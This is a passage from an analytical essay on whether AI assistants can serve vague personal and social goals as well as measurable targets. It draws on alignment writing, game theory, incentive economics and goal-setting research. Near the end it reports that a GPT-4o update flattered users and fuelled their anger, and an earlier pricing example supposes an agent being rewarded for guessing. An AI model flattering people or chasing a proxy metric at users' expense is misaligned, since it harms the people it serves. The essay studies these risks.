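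The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts by this measure, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Choosing experiments takes judgement, so this is evidence that AI can learn judgement when it has a clear score to aim at. *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* tested the earlier stage of deciding what is worth pursuing, which remained harder for the models. Ruth's assistant has to make that kind of decision whenever she asks what would make her life better. When she asks how to get two evenings a week off, its task is closer to choosing experiments.

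Agents have also attempted entire research projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers' original authors rejected the results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show the same gap between carrying out a task and knowing what would count as a worthwhile answer.

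### Whether the gap is widening

METR's November report included both checkable tasks and tasks that depend on judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reported. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, though a model can improve and still be poor at them.

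In the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who think human institutions will set the pace of AI's effects, described a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. Skill at open-ended tasks may instead follow skill at verifiable ones after a delay.

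It is surprisingly easy to confuse these two possibilities. Suppose that a model's time horizon on checkable tasks is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, which makes it about ten times as long after a year. Suppose also that its horizon on uncheckable tasks is always exactly one year behind:

| | Checkable tasks | Uncheckable tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | about 24 hours |
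| In one year | 270 hours | 27 hours | 243 hours |

The ratio stays at ten to one and the delay at one year, even though the difference in hours grows tenfold and could reasonably look like a widening gap. Researchers would have to find that the ratio or the delay is increasing to show that uncheckable work is falling further behind.

One comparison suggests that AI can handle much longer tasks on benchmarks than in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology commentator Naam (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies' horizons also double every 3.6 months, a ratio of 33 means they lag the benchmarks by about 18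 months. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the lag was increasing.

This is only indirect evidence about vague goals, because much of the work inside a company can still be checked, even though it involves unclear instructions, unfamiliar code and colleagues with their own preferences. Naam's comparison shows that skill may not carry over well from tidy tasks to messy ones, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from the difficulty of checking the result.

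*TasteVal* found that scores relative to the human expert doubled every 14.6 months across 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with no sign of acceleration. This is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because METR measures the length of tasks a model can finish rather than the quality of its results. Doubling that length may require much less than a doubling in quality. The steady rise over three years is evidence against the idea that AI cannot learn this kind of judgement at all.

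*TASTE* gave older and newer models the same hard-to-check task, which is the kind of comparison needed to settle the dispute. But its margin of error, about 10 points for each model, is too large to show whether models are improving. Owen and Bye describe progress on their research task as exceptionally fast, but that task has a measurable result.

The evidence therefore counts against the reply's third premise for now. Today's models are worse at work that is hard to score, at least in AI research. Nobody has shown that this gap is shrinking, but the evidence is too thin to establish that it will last. None of these tests measured how well a model can help someone live well over several years. The gap might be larger there because feedback is so slow, or smaller because much of what people need is already familiar.

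A constant delay would affect Ruth and a society differently. If help with vague goals stayed 18 months behind help with measurable ones, Ruth's assistant would still improve every year and might soon be good enough for anything she wanted to ask. A society trying to become wiser would have the same improving help, but the firms and governments around it would always have help with their measurable goals that was 18 months more advanced.

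## Can people with vague goals gather resources now and decide later?

Ruth can open a savings account before she defines flourishing, because money will help her whether she retrains as a teacher, stays in nursing or moves to the coast. According to the reply's fourth premise, anyone with an unsettled goal can do the same by giving their assistant an interim task that is much easier to measure, such as building up savings, and choosing later what the savings are for.

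Gathering resources now and deciding later is the reply's best answer to the competitive worry, because it works even if AI is better at measurable goals than vague ones. While Ruth makes up her mind, her assistant works on growing her savings, which is the kind of work AI does best, so they should grow about as fast as a firm's.

### An interim task for the assistant

Christiano calls what the assistant should gather "flexible influence". It covers money, power and other means that people can put to many uses, which they can choose later. Christiano suggested instructing the assistant to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The second half of that instruction matters as much as the first, because an assistant could double Ruth's wealth on paper by putting it all into a business that she doesn't understand and can't sell, which would leave her with fewer choices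 than before.

The assistant needs to know very little about its user to begin. Christiano argued that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as it would by following a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. It could get into a good position first and ask about the user's goals later.

Christiano hopes that aligned AI will eventually let people separate competition from deliberation. At present, if one of two rivals stops to think for a few years, the other pulls ahead. If their assistants did all the work of earning and defending resources, both could think for as long as they liked, because their own efforts would add little to the competition.

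Gathering resources is harder to measure than it looks, though. A bank statement shows a number, but Christiano has pointed out that the owner cares about who really controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend the money. He also imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily checked figure. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill, and its software would become impossible to maintain. So Ruth can't tell whether her assistant is doing its job just by checking her balance once a year. A firm that wants revenue has the same problem, so it has no great advantage over her here.

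### Why a majority could keep its share

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, supplied the mathematics behind this plan in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In these games, players compete for shares that always add up to 1. The games are also symmetric, meaning a player's share depends on what everyone does, not on who the player is.

Suppose 100 investors have equal resources. One has a fixed plan, and the other 99 want to decide later. Each can mine either nickel or cobalt, and nobody knows which will be valuable. If the investor with the plan chooses nickel with probability 0.7 and cobalt with probability 0.3, each of the others can choose at random with the same probabilities. All 100 are then in the same position, so whichever metal proves valuable, each can expect 1 percent of the total and the 99 together can expect 99 percent.

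Taylor proved the general result that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the shares. The coalition can split into groups the size of its rival rather than act as a single body, and each group needs only as much internal coordination as the rival has.

The theorem gives minorities no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's examples, everyone picks a number and those who picked the most popular one split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly the whole prize, however well the others play. The guarantee for majorities rises in steps as the coalition grows, and a commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds can get no more than half. So the theorem can reassure undecided people if they own most of the world's resources between them, but not if they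 are a small community surrounded by firms.

Taylor also warned that the majority has to know something about its rival's strategy, and that real strategies depend on circumstances. If the lone investor buys the land beside a new port, the other 99 can't buy the same land. They would have to copy how the investor spots opportunities, and Taylor thought it was not obvious how to infer that from the investor's actions.

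Christiano built on this result in 2019 with the broader strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can show that the second player in certain games has no guaranteed way to win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. Ruth's assistant would plan with the same methods as a firm's assistant, without having to spy on it, and pay the proceeds into a different account.

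Christiano was comparing people with unaligned AIs. He thought the assumption was most likely to fail because developers might learn to build powerful AI without learning to align it. That failure wouldn't occur if every assistant were obedient. Christiano listed ten other ways the assumption could fail and concluded that it isn't really true, but is close enough for people to act as if it were.

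### Advantages that others cannot copy

Some of those ten failures would favour people whose goals are explicit or measurable. Large groups may be more effective when they pursue short-term metrics, or broader goals modelled on them. A society that wants wisdom could not then match a more productive neighbour by copying its methods, because that would mean adopting the metric as its goal. Christiano worried about this less than about AI alignment, partly because institutions still seemed considerably weaker than individual humans in the sense that matters here. But Christiano also said it would be a greater concern if AI alignment weren't an issue, and both sides of this dispute assume that it isn't.

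Explicit goals also make it easier to strike a bargain. Two companies that want only revenue can start a joint venture and agree to split the profits 60–40. Two towns that want to become wiser can pool their money, but neither knows what it will want the money for, so they need rules for making future decisions together and somebody to settle disputes. If actors with explicit goals can form efficient coalitions and undecided ones can't, Taylor's symmetry no longer holds, because the other 99 groups are as large as the rival but get less done.

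Christiano thought this problem would probably stay small because people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways of governing what they share. For example, the two towns could divide the profits every year and let each council decide how to use its half.

Persuasion is harder to deal with. If simple ideologies do spread more easily than subtle values, people with subtle values can't copy that advantage, and having plenty of money does little to protect them. Ruth's savings could grow as fast as everyone else's for twenty years and then go to a cause that somebody talked her into. The longer she leaves her goal open, the more chances other people have to shape it.

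An undecided principal also has to stay alive until they decide. A written instruction to raise revenue can outlast a firm's founder, but if Ruth dies before she has made up her mind, nobody else can finish deciding for her. Christiano noted that "do what this human wants" is a simple goal only for an AI that has the human at hand. An assistant with that goal therefore has the extra task of protecting the human, whom a ruthless rival could threaten.

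### The price of living well in the meantime

The last exception on Christiano's list is that people want things besides influence over the future. Suppose 99 percent of resources belong to people who devote a tenth of what they have to the long-term future, and 1 percent belongs to an actor who devotes everything to it. The people contribute 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 units and the actor contributes 1. If influence is proportional to what each side puts in, the actor's share is:

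1 / (9.9 + 1) ≈ 0.09

So the actor with 1 percent of the resources gets about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano described this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might take back by taxing people who save.

The gap can keep growing, however, if one side spends money that would otherwise have earned returns. Suppose two sides start with equal wealth and both earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its returns on living well now, so its wealth grows by 8 percent a year.

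| Years | Wealth of the side that reinvests everything | Wealth of the side that spends a fifth of its returns | Spending side's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 25 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 39% |
| 50 | 117 | 47 | 29% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 2,200 | 14% |

After 50 years, the side that spends is 47 times as rich as it was at the start and has lived well throughout. Ruth would probably be delighted with that, but a society that wants a say in how the world develops may be less pleased, because it would hold only about 29 percent of the total wealth.

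A large head start helps for a long time. If the spending side began with 99 percent of the resources, its rival would need about 250 years to catch up. Faster growth would shorten that to about 44 years if AI raised returns to 100 percent a year and the spending side still spent a fifth of them.

This calculation doesn't depend on how vague anyone's goal is. An undecided society that reinvested everything would grow as fast as the most single-minded firm, and a firm that paid a fifth of its returns to its shareholders would fall behind at the same rate as the society that spends. Both fall behind because they spend in the present. People who want to flourish are more likely to fall behind only because flourishing includes living well now, which requires some spending.

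Christiano's tax would work here too. A 20 percent tax on the returns of the side that reinvests everything would slow its growth to 8 percent and keep each side's share constant. But the majority would need a government able to collect the tax, and would have to act while it was still a majority.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end, and that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors will end up in control. They say that inequality from accumulating capital tended to correct itself in the past, but they think advanced AI and robotics will probably stop that from happening.

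Trammell and Patel also point out that savers don't all have access to the same returns. When they wrote, private markets were producing much of the wealth from AI, and only large investors could enter them. The sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI, but an ordinary American could not hold one through a workplace pension. Ruth's assistant can't copy an investment that isn't open to her. This puts small savers at a disadvantage even if they spend nothing, though a small firm with a precise revenue target would have the same problem.

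### Handing over the whole game

The plan asks the assistant to keep its principal in control, and Wei Dai suspected that this would slow the assistant down. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI can see that their opponent is gaining a better position, but can't stop it without letting an AI of their own choose every move. A player who insists on approving each move will lose to one who lets an AI choose them all. Similarly, people may not recognise which resources will matter, such as a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop, and so never ask their assistants to acquire them.

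Christiano answered that the user doesn't have to choose specific actions. An aligned assistant serves people's short-term preferences, and the relevant one here is the broad preference to gain influence and stay in control of it, not an instruction like "start a car company". The assistant can decide which resources are worth having by drawing on everything that rival AIs know. If the user expects a rival's resources to be more useful than their own, the assistant can serve the user by doing what the rival does.

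Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier descriptions had involved much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. "Short-term preference" seemed to have a narrow meaning when Christiano was arguing that an AI would be safe and a broad one when he was arguing that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow versions described a step in training, and that the finished assistant would be far more capable.

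Christiano's answer seems right but incomplete. Savers already let fund managers choose investments without approving every trade, and the broad instruction requires the same kind of trust. But an AI playing chess can give up a knight for a better position without asking because players don't care what happens to their pieces. Ruth's assistant might calculate that she would save fastest by working nights for three more years, or by selling her flat, which is near her friends. A firm can say in advance what it is willing to give up for revenue, but Ruth hasn't decided what she is willing to give up, so her assistant has to come back and ask. She can still let it choose her investments, but a rival who also lets an assistant decide what to give up will sometimes move faster.

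### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a more extreme kind of rival in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. He assumes that alignment has succeeded and that AI does the work, so human values can compete even though human workers can't. He compares this to hiring a security guard to protect your children, where the guard's labour is directed by your values.

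Carlsmith then distinguishes two ways competition can still turn out badly. In an arms race, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and spending the savings on something else, so they have a reason to negotiate. The problem is more serious when one side has an advantage that the others can't copy and doesn't want to give it up. Carlsmith's example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

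Suppose that burning everything in a galaxy lets an agent reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. Somebody who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people would refuse, and so would an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips, because both need the material. The locust would burn it, because all it wants is to consume quickly. The others can't copy the locust without destroying what they were competing for, and they have nothing better to offer it in a deal. A side in the table above that reinvested everything forever would be somewhat like the locust, because its wealth would keep growing but it would never use any of it.

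Carlsmith also mentions more familiar advantages, such as the extra options open to an agent that is willing to lie or steal. Agents that reflect less may also move faster, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. That would directly threaten any plan to gather resources first and think carefully afterwards.

The usual remedy is to constrain competition, for instance by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents. Carlsmith believes the best futures would need a lot of this, but he finds it frightening, because an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could become tyrannical or stop the world from learning and changing.

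One objection from the audience was that markets reward goodness, since companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to people's wishes in proportion to their money. If so, the side whose share fell from 50 to 29 percent has also lost much of its influence over what markets produce. Carlsmith conceded that it was a little unfair to pick the locust from the whole range of possible values. No set of values could beat every conceivable rival, and real competition may never produce the locust's.

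A reader of the transcript thought it about 80 percent likely that whoever reaches resources in space first will be able to defend them easily. On that view, leaving the locusts entirely alone would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. Easy defence would protect what undecided people already own, but it would also make arriving early more important. The comments raised the possibility of a race to launch space probes, which would put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage.

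The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats all evolved through competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Competition also doesn't always leave a single winner. Many kinds of plankton survive, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. When one species becomes very common, natural selection favours others that specialise in countering it.

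Millidge's argument depends on several conditions, including roughly equal power and repeated dealings between agents who remember how others behaved. An agent that is stronger than any other may still have to cooperate, because the rest can join forces against it. It has much less need to cooperate once it is stronger than all of them together. A single owner with the 71 percent that the table gives to the side that reinvests everything would already have passed that point. Competition may well preserve values we would recognise, but it is least likely to do so after one side has pulled far ahead.

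### What does not keep while one waits

Even if savings grow on schedule, some of what people are saving for may not be available later. People can't store up sleep, and someone who puts off seeing friends for 20 years may not have the same friends at the end. Saving first and flourishing later would work only if people could buy flourishing all at once.

If a society postpones its decision for 50 years, many of those who chose to save will be dead, and the grandchildren who decide in their place may want something else. Christiano isn't very worried about this, because many generations before us also gave way to the next, and later generations may be wiser. His argument is less reassuring for someone who wants to preserve a particular tradition.

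Delay can also prevent agreements. Two rivals who don't yet know which of them will become more powerful both have a reason to promise to treat the loser well. If they talk slowly while their assistants compete at full speed, one may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and will no longer have the same reason to promise. Christiano suggested that they could make a minimal agreement early and work out the details later, which means an undecided society would still have to settle a few things before it had finished thinking.

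People who gather resources now would also need good judgement when they later choose how to use them. Christiano guessed that the future would lose about a fifth of its potential value to poor deliberation, while Wei Dai thought the loss could easily be more than half. One of Wei Dai's reasons was that competition may have kept people's reasoning sound in the past. If assistants take over the competing, communities could develop bad habits of reasoning without being put at a disadvantage. Christiano shared some of this concern, because he had found it reassuring that the most dysfunctional ways of thinking tend to die out.

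People become wiser partly through practice. A town that votes on matters such as a flood wall, and lives with the results, learns to weigh evidence and listen to the people affected. If it invested all its money and put off that learning, it would grow richer but be no better at deciding how to use its wealth. So it has to spend some of its returns on becoming wiser now, which slows its growth. It could make up for the slower growth if wiser people also make better investments. If its return rose from 10 percent to 12.5 percent, the town could spend a fifth of its returns and still grow by 10 percent a year, as fast as a rival that earned 10 percent and reinvested it all.

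## Why do people and organisations choose measurable targets?

Even a perfect assistant can serve a vague goal only if somebody gives it one. The town council that wanted to become wiser could ask its assistant to help residents weigh evidence, but it might ask for cheaper meetings instead. The councillors might do this even if they care more about wisdom than money, because measurable targets are easier to write into a contract and often help people get more done. People who work towards a number for long enough can also forget why they wanted it.

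### Paying for work that nobody can measure

Economists have a standard account of how to pay someone whose job includes both measurable and unmeasurable tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect the teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to concentrate on what is tested and take time away from curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

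In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures with some error, and higher skills such as curiosity, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each point on the test. The best bonus is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on curiosity. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more of a burden as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much the burden of one task grows when the teacher does more of the other. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the test scores.

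The numerator is the school's net gain when the teacher puts one more unit of effort into basic skills. The teacher gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of work on curiosity to do this, so the numerator subtracts their value to the school. The denominator lowers the bonus when scores depend heavily on luck, because a teacher who dislikes risk will want a higher salary if it is unpredictable.

Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth £1 to the school, a unit of effort on basic skills adds one point on average, and C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1. If the tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 1/2, or 50p a point. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the teacher gives up half a unit of effort on curiosity for each extra unit on basic skills. The school then gains only 50p from each extra unit, and the best bonus falls to 0.5/1.75, or about 29p a point.

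| Situation | C₁₂ | Value of curiosity | Best bonus per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks don't compete | 0 | £1 | 50p |
| The tasks compete | 0.5 | £1 | 29p |
| The tasks compete and curiosity is worth more | 0.5 | £2 | 0p |
| Work on one task makes the other easier | −0.5 | £1 | 86p |

In the third case, the best bonus would be zero even if the test were perfectly accurate, because every gain of £1 worth of basic skills would come with a loss of £1 worth of curiosity. The model assumes that teachers will put some effort into encouraging curiosity without extra pay, as most teachers probably would.

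Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A builder rushing to earn the bonus would neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't easily specify. Commercial construction contracts often include such bonuses, because commercial buyers are better able to set and check quality standards.

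The model so far seems to favour vague goals, since a sensible employer will avoid paying by numbers when something important can't be measured. But measurable work also has advantages. If an employer can divide tasks between two equally able workers, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, along with stronger incentives and a heavier workload. Measurable work is also easier to buy from outsiders. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies were most likely to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives where it was hard to measure what each person sold.

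### When the worker is an aligned AI

All of this depends on the teacher having interests of their own. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if a worker and an employer have the same objective, the employer gets the best possible result without incentive pay. An intent-aligned assistant, by definition, comes close to sharing its user's objective. It doesn't find one task more tiresome than another or worry about an unpredictable salary, so a head teacher could ask it for good teaching and let it decide how to divide its effort between basic skills and curiosity.

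The contractual reason for choosing measurable targets therefore mostly doesn't apply between a user and an assistant. Ruth doesn't have to offer her assistant a bonus for each evening she spends with friends. The assistant still has to understand how much those evenings matter to her, but she doesn't need to manage its motives.

The people around an aligned assistant still have their own interests. Suppose a foundation funds a group of schools and pays the director according to test scores, because it can't observe curiosity from a distance. The director asks an aligned assistant to raise scores, and the assistant asks whether curiosity matters too. The director says it does, but adds that the foundation will appoint someone else if scores fall. An assistant trying to do what the director wants will then concentrate on scores.

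The foundation could replace the director with an AI and ask it directly for good schools, which would remove one person from the chain. But most large organisations have longer chains. Savers give money to a fund, the fund's managers vote for a board, and the board appoints executives. Each group judges the next by something it can check. An AI that obeys the executives doesn't by itself help the savers see whether the firm is doing anything worthwhile.

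AI might even justify relying more on measurement. The two kinds of teaching compete in the example because the teacher has limited time and energy. If an assistant took over enough of the work to bring C₁₂ down to 0, the best bonus would rise from 29p to 50p. The bonus would also harm curiosity less, because teachers would no longer have to neglect it to raise scores. In practice, the two kinds of teaching would probably still compete for lesson time and money.

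### Paying an AI agent by the answer

A business that buys an AI service has the same difficulty as the foundation, because the vendor has its own interest in what it sells. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, a customer service company formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the two companies would offer businesses agents that "deliver measurable outcomes at scale".

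Businesses use Fin's AI agent to answer their customers' questions, and pay $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that this pricing lets support teams easily compare the cost of AI with the cost of human staff, and ties Intercom's revenue to how well the agent performs. More than 7,000 teams were using the agent by March 2026, with an average resolution rate of 67 percent.

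Nobody can directly observe whether a customer's problem has gone away, so the contract uses a proxy. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. When a business uses Fin with another company's helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence counts as a resolution. A frustrated customer who gives up therefore counts as a success. The business pays nothing if the agent notices the frustration and passes the customer to a person, or if the agent asks a clarifying question that the customer never answers.

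This could reward an agent for guessing. Imagine that 100 customers send an ambiguous question. If the agent answers at once, it helps 60 of them, another 20 ask for more help, and 20 leave without replying. The vendor can charge $79.20 for 80 conversations. If the agent asks a clarifying question first, 25 customers don't reply and the other 75 get the right answer. The vendor then earns only $74.25, although the agent has helped 15 more people.

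The figures are invented, and if only 10 customers failed to reply, asking clarifying questions would earn the vendor more. Fin also cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and a business that keeps losing customers can stop using the agent. Charging per resolution is probably better for customers than charging per message, which would reward long conversations. But the example shows how a contract could discourage clarifying questions even if the model would otherwise ask them.

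The company has since changed what it charges for. Its earlier measure did not count cases where the agent gathered the details of a disputed payment and then handed the case to a person for approval, although many businesses wanted it to do this. Fin now also charges $0.99 when the agent completes a procedure that the business designed to end in a handover, and $9.99 when it identifies a promising sales prospect.

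Optimists expect people to make this kind of repair when a proxy goes wrong. The new measure better reflects what the businesses want, but it still counts completed actions and doesn't show whether customers were better off afterwards. A business that wants its customers to trust it in ten years would find it much harder to set prices based on that goal.

### Whether specific goals improve performance

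Many people choose measurable targets for themselves even when no contract requires it, because targets help them work. In 2002, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed decades of research and found that people with specific, difficult goals consistently did better than people told to do their best. In meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, the difference ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. This means the average person with such a goal did better than about 66 to 79 percent of those told to do their best.

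According to Locke and Latham, a specific goal directs people's attention to the task, makes them try harder and for longer, and leads them to look for better methods. Someone who is only trying to do their best can be satisfied with a wide range of results.

However, the experiments could only compare performance that researchers knew how to score. If factory workers meet an output target by neglecting the machines, a study that counts only output will record a success. Locke and Latham also report that goals have smaller effects on complex tasks. When people don't yet know how to do something, they can do worse with a demanding target than when told to do their best, and a goal of learning how to do it works better. Ruth is in that position when she considers how to live.

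In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman argued more broadly that researchers and managers had overprescribed goals and underestimated their side effects, which include neglect of anything outside the goal, excessive risk-taking, cheating and less enjoyment of the work. In one of their examples, the retailer Sears set its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Similarly, employees at the bank Wells Fargo later created millions of customer accounts to meet very ambitious sales targets, according to Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019).

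Locke and Latham replied that their critics relied too much on anecdotes. A few scandals can't show how often goals do harm, but neither can the experiments, because much of the harm happens in areas they didn't measure.

Most of what makes specific goals work for people should not apply to an intent-aligned assistant, which doesn't need a target to keep it interested. But a specific goal also provides information about what counts as success. An assistant trying to free two of Ruth's evenings each week can check its plan against her calendar and try again if the plan fails. If its goal is instead to make her life less tiring, it has to decide for itself how much rest is enough.

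The assistant can get much of this benefit by setting specific goals within the vague one. "Two free evenings a week by March" is a sensible step towards flourishing, and Ruth may try harder with something definite to aim for. If the evenings turn out lonely, she and the assistant can choose another step. This works as long as both of them remember that the evenings were only a means to flourishing.

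Alignment also changes the risk of cheating. An assistant working for Wells Fargo would understand that the bank wanted real customers, so it would have no reason to invent accounts. But a branch manager about to lose their job over the target might want fake accounts, and an assistant that served only the manager could help create them unless its developer's rules prevented it.

### When the measure replaces the aim

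The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring mainly about their step count. Nguyen objects partly because people then stop adjusting their values to suit their own lives and accept a standard that somebody else designed for everyone.

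Value capture is a more serious problem for the reply than a badly designed contract, because it changes what the principal wants. The school director in the earlier example still cares about curiosity, and would be delighted if the assistant protected it without lowering scores. A director whose values had been captured would sincerely say that a good education means high scores. If the assistant asked this director clarifying questions, it would get clear, confident answers and then pursue the wrong thing. It could appeal to what the director would want on reflection, but it would have to be right about that and find a respectful way to raise it.

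Accounting researchers study a similar habit among managers called surrogation, which means acting as though a measure of a strategy were the strategy itself. For example, a firm might adopt the strategy of satisfying its customers and track it with survey scores, and its managers might then start to treat the scores as the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects this. People were most likely to confuse the measure with the strategy when their pay depended on a single measure, and less likely when it depended on several. So a pay contract can affect what people think they are trying to achieve as well as how hard they try.

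A later paper by Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, examined whether managers surrogate less when they help to decide the strategy. Managers who chose the strategy surrogated less. The researchers were surprised not to find the same benefit from deliberating about the strategy, which is a central part of choosing one.

If this also holds for personal goals, Ruth may still become preoccupied with a weekly well-being score that an assistant picks for her, even if the assistant first discusses flourishing with her at length. She might be safer choosing the score herself, which would count in favour of OpenAI's rule that a model should leave such decisions to the user. The experiments only suggest this, because they concerned business strategy, not private life.

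Vague goals may be especially easy to replace with measurable targets. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that people are often tempted to measure whatever is easy to measure, particularly when the goal is unclear. Counting a programmer's lines of code is easier than judging how well the code works. A committee whose members want different things may also compromise on a measure that serves none of their aims. A town that wanted to be wiser could face both problems, and might end up counting how many residents attend its meetings.

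Manheim suggests several precautions. People can imagine in advance how somebody might exploit a measure, use several measures, keep the details secret or decide afterwards what to measure. But secrecy can make people distrust the system, and the long discussions that help a group clarify its aims are often not worthwhile for small decisions. Some of these precautions are less necessary with an intent-aligned assistant, since it isn't trying to exploit the measure. The precautions would do little to help a principal who had come to believe that the measure was the goal.

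### When maximising a measure does harm

It can still be reasonable to use a proxy, because finding out what matters takes time and may be impossible. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a proxy leaves people worse off. It starts from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020, in which many features of the world contribute to how good it is, but the proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, people in the model eventually have to give up some of one feature to get more of another.

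In one of Neth's examples, the true value of the world is the sum of happiness, x, which people can measure, and beauty, y, which they can't. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. The best possible world has about 3.3 of each, for a total of about 6.6. If people maximise happiness alone, they get about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

Whether that is a loss depends on where they started:

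| Starting point | Total value at the start | Total after maximising happiness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising a proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level. For example, if the proxy measures happiness but not beauty, then as long as any beauty remains, people can give some up and use the resources to produce more happiness.

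Neth then identifies two conditions under which this is bad. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if the best possible world contains more than the minimum of at least one feature that the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best world, but it may still improve on the present one, as it does for people who start with 2 of each. The second and stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if the world already has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and losing all of that feature would make things worse than they are now, whatever people gained in return. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

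These conditions help explain why sensible people disagree about measurable targets. A crude target may help a failing school or someone whose life is in disarray, because they have little to lose by neglecting everything else. A school that already does many things well has more to lose. Ruth's sleep is more like the first case, and her friendships are more like the second, since people still invite her to concerts.

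Neth also compares the value lost by using a proxy with the value lost in finding and pursuing what matters. In the example, the best world is worth about 2.4 more than the one with the most happiness, so learning the true goal is worthwhile if doing so loses less value than that. This gives the reply some support. If an assistant can help Ruth work out what she wants with a few good questions, she has less reason to settle for a number. If working that out would take her ten years, she might do better with the number, at least for a while.

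The harm in the model occurs in the long run, and the mathematics doesn't determine how soon it begins. Neth considers switching to a new proxy, using several at once, or stopping when things start to get worse. Stopping is the most practical, but people have to be able to notice the decline. Ruth would probably notice within a few months if her assistant had filled every evening with paid work, but a society might not notice for decades that its citizens had become less curious.

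An intent-aligned assistant wouldn't normally push a proxy this far, because it would treat the number only as a clue to what its principal wants. It is more likely to do so if the principal insists on the number, either to satisfy an investor or because they now care about nothing else.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

AI developers have to choose measures too. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

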